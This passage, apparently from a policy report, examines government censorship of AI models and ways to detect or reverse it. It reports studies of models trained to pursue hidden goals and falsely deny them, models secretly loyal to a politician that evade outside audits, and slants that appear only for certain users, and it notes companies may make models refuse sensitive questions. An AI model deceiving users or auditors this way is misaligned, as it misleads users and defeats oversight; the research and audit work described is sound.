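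Asking a model to admit that its answers were false works no better. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen models whether their previous answers on censored subjects were inaccurate or biased. One was fairly good at admitting to false answers but also confessed after some truthful ones. The other confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. When the researchers presented the same answers as another model's work, the Qwen models judged them almost as well as an uncensored American model did. They could recognise a false statement about Tiananmen, but this doesn't reveal why they made it.

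### Looking inside open models

Access to a model's weights helps researchers tell whether it is suppressing facts or lacks them. Casademunt and colleagues asked the two Qwen models 90 questions on 12 censored topics, ten times each, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. One model produced 26 percent of the facts. After the researchers trained it on general examples of honesty, it produced 73 percent. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so the model must already have contained the additional facts.

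Researchers can also look for signs of falsehood in the numbers a model computes as it answers. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on more than 150,000 conversations, about half of which contained falsehoods, then applied them to answers to the same 90 questions about China. In every model but the smallest, the detectors rated a false answer as more suspicious than a truthful one at least 98 percent of the time.

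Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that another model had classified as clearly false or clearly truthful. Their detectors are meant to detect statements that the model being tested represents as false. They are not designed to catch reframing in which every sentence is true, and they would probably miss a falsehood that the model had learned as fact.

The detectors had more mixed results with eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They distinguished false denials from honest ones well in five models, less well in two and poorly in one. One of the five promoted an invented cloud company, but only to business customers. When the model's instructions described the user as a free customer, the detector no longer flagged the model's denials. If a company directed its model's answers only for users in one country, a test in another country might also miss it.

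Both studies began with a list of topics that Chinese models were known to censor. An auditor worried about a new government might have no such list. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a second, apparently clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary requests. They then looked for questions on which the imitation failed, because the suspect model might be doing something unusual on those. Questions on subjects sensitive in China stood out in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but not in a Llama model used as a control.

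Haselhorst and colleagues also gave a model a political slant that appeared only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Their method ranked questions related to the slant well above chance, but its ten most suspicious groups of questions indicated this slant less well than three other behaviours they had planted. The method also needs a clean model for comparison, and there might be none if a government had pressed every developer to adopt the same slant.

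*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared the internal patterns of a Qwen model with those of Meta's Llama 3.1. It found a pattern in Qwen linked to agreement with the Communist Party. Strengthening that pattern produced propaganda, and weakening it made an answer about Tiananmen more truthful. In Llama it found a pattern linked to American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely superior. Most of the differences the method flagged meant little, and it couldn't show whether a pattern came from deliberate training or from ordinary text. The Llama result is a warning that a model can contain a national slant even if no government asked for it.

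Company records can reveal hidden training that questioning a model does not. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be secretly loyal to one politician. Standard outside tests never detected the loyalty unless the testers knew whom the models favoured, but screening the training data did reveal it. An auditor would also need the company's correspondence to find out whether an official had asked for the training.

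### What reversal has achieved

The best-known attempt to remove political censorship from an open model is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained by the American AI search company Perplexity. Naseh and colleagues report that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and used 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and found that it reasoned as well as the original.

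However, some of the censorship returned when Perplexity compressed the model, storing each parameter less precisely to save memory. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a version with 70 billion parameters. When compressed, it refused ten groups of topics, including human rights and China's political system, but it refused none of them when uncompressed. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service had been using the compressed version, a problem Perplexity had fixed by 8 April 2025. Retraining had apparently weakened the censorship without erasing it, and the company had missed this because it tested a different version from the one its customers used.

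Activation steering requires no retraining. It cut the large Qwen model's political refusals from 92 to 24 percent. García-Ferrero and colleagues regard this as complete removal because some of the test questions were potentially harmful, such as calls for insurrection. Apart from its loss on the engineering test, the model's scores fell only slightly, from 95.7 to 93.9 percent in programming and from 96.7 to 96.1 percent in school mathematics. The researchers measured whether the model answered political questions but not whether the answers were correct.

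An uncensored answer may still be wrong. Frank removed the pattern for political sensitivity from four models and considers the removal successful in three. But in a sample of 32 replies from those three, the number of accurate ones rose only from 15 to 17. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, most replies named the wrong event or date. Casademunt and colleagues also found that none of their methods completely eliminated false answers.

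Whoever retrains a model has to decide which answers are correct. Perplexity used human annotators and AI judges to identify evasive replies, and a ministry could do the same with annotators who shared its opinions. Reversal is therefore a safeguard only if several independent groups can do it and users can compare the results. Users of closed models can't retrain them this way because they can't change the weights.

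### Making companies disclose requests

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training until after its release. It also wants them to publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law. When a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced a reply, the Board says the company should tell the user and name the country and the restriction. Such notices have a precedent in social media, where Meta in 2024 adopted the Board's recommendation to tell users why it had removed their posts, including when a government had asked for the removal.

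Such notices would work best for filters. A company that blocks replies about the king of Thailand because of Thai law can give the filter a notice that cites the law. It could not label a restriction in the weights as precisely, because it usually can't trace a refusal to particular training examples. It could at least publish a list of topics it has trained the model to hold back on.

Disclosure also doesn't help when there was no request. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor suggests that companies' inadequate checks, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects the Board measured. The Board's other main recommendation would be more useful in those cases. It asks companies to look for, report and correct restrictive speech norms that their models have learned by accident.

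A government that wanted to hide its role could forbid companies to publish its requests. Companies could respond by naming the countries that forbid disclosure, if the law allowed it. A government could also avoid making requests. If a president complains about a chatbot in a speech, developers will understand what the president wants without receiving a request they could report. Information requests to government agencies have revealed little so far, as Asare-Kyei describes, and a company that complied willingly might not want to reveal more.

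### Making officials disclose them

FIRE's proposed Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act would require federal officials to disclose their contacts with online services about moderating content. If the head of an agency phoned a company to complain about an answer on overdose deaths, the public would learn of the call.

Requiring officials to disclose their requests has an advantage over banning coercion because nobody would have to prove a threat. An official who hid even a polite request would break the law. Disclosure could also help users prove in court that a particular official caused a particular restriction.

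But officials would have to report on themselves, and those who most want to hide a call are the least likely to report it. An agency could also put its demands into a purchasing contract, or ask a company to add a claim instead of removing one, and then argue that neither counts as moderating content. The proposal covers only federal officials, so it would not have applied to Missouri's attorney general, though FIRE recommends similar laws for the states.

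A company that received an undisclosed call could expose the official who made it. It would have good reason to if it objected to the request, but not if it hoped for a contract or a favourable merger review. The law would therefore need to protect employees who report such calls, and its penalties would need to remain enforceable after the administration that broke it leaves office.

The First Amendment's limit on coercion is a further safeguard, but a determined government would use the methods that courts restrict least, such as running its own chatbot or choosing suppliers whose models already give the answers it likes. American courts also can't protect users from restrictions that a foreign government imposes on companies in its own country.

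### Publishing rules for the model's behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave, so outsiders can test the models against them. If a company promises balanced treatment of political questions but its model will criticise only one party, the company has to explain the difference. If it changes the rules just after an official complains, journalists can compare the old and new versions.

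However, published rules don't show how a company trained its model. Even an honest company may fail to make its model follow the rules, as the Grok incidents showed for system prompts. A dishonest company could add thirty censored examples to the training data without changing the published rules. Broadly worded rules also leave room for pressure, since a rule telling a model to be "balanced" could justify giving an official claim the same weight as the evidence against it.

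The documents would be a better safeguard if independent auditors could compare them with the training data, the filters and the model in use. Perplexity's compressed model showed that testing a different version isn't enough. An auditor would still miss a phone call that left no record, but the company would find it harder to act on the call without leaving a trace in its files.

### Open weights and competing suppliers

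Once a company releases a model's weights, a government can't change every copy. It could order the company to censor the next version, but people could keep using the old one. Researchers can also inspect an open model and publish an altered version, as Perplexity did.

But most people don't run models themselves. A government could pressure cloud providers and app stores, or require phone makers to install filters, as China's national standard does. An old model also becomes less useful as events move on. If it searches the web, the government can still try to influence the pages it finds. Switching to another open model may only replace one government's influence with another's, since García-Ferrero and colleagues count Chinese models among the best open-weight models.

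Competition helps with closed models too. Suppose a government has an 80 percent chance of persuading each of five large companies to give its preferred answer. If each company decides independently, the chance that all five will comply is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, leaving a 67 percent chance that at least one will refuse. But companies that fear the same regulator won't decide independently. If they tend to make the same choice, the chance that all five will comply could approach 80 percent.

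Suppliers in several countries therefore offer more protection than the same number of suppliers under one government. Users also need to know which model an app uses, and somebody has to compare the models regularly, because users who see only a plausible answer have no reason to switch.

### When safeguards become tools of pressure

Tests for neutrality can help an official who wants to punish a company. Suppose the official tests a perfectly neutral model on 20 separate topics, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, and the official could publish only that result. The official could also get a damaging result without any false alarms by choosing the questions, because almost every model will look slanted on some topic.

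Missouri's attorney general sent OpenAI a letter over a single ranking of presidents. FIRE argues that the letter showed every developer that one politically sensitive answer could lead to an investigation. A company might respond by making its model refuse such questions, which would leave users with less information and give officials fewer answers to object to.

Disclosure carries a similar risk when only the government receives the information, as under the US budget office's rules for suppliers. Officials could search a company's system prompts for instructions they dislike and privately demand changes. If the company had to publish the prompts, outsiders could see what changed after an official complained.

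Methods for inspecting models can also help a government control what models say. If it supplied the labels for true and false, a government could use a detector of political falsehoods to find answers that depart from its own account.

These risks are smaller if the people who judge a model's answers have no power to punish its developer. Several independent organisations could publish their questions in advance, test the same models and report every result, including those that show no slant. Confidential training records could go to an auditor whom neither the company nor the government can dismiss. Officials could still read the published results and complain about them, but under a law like the SMART Act they would have to disclose any complaint they made to the company.
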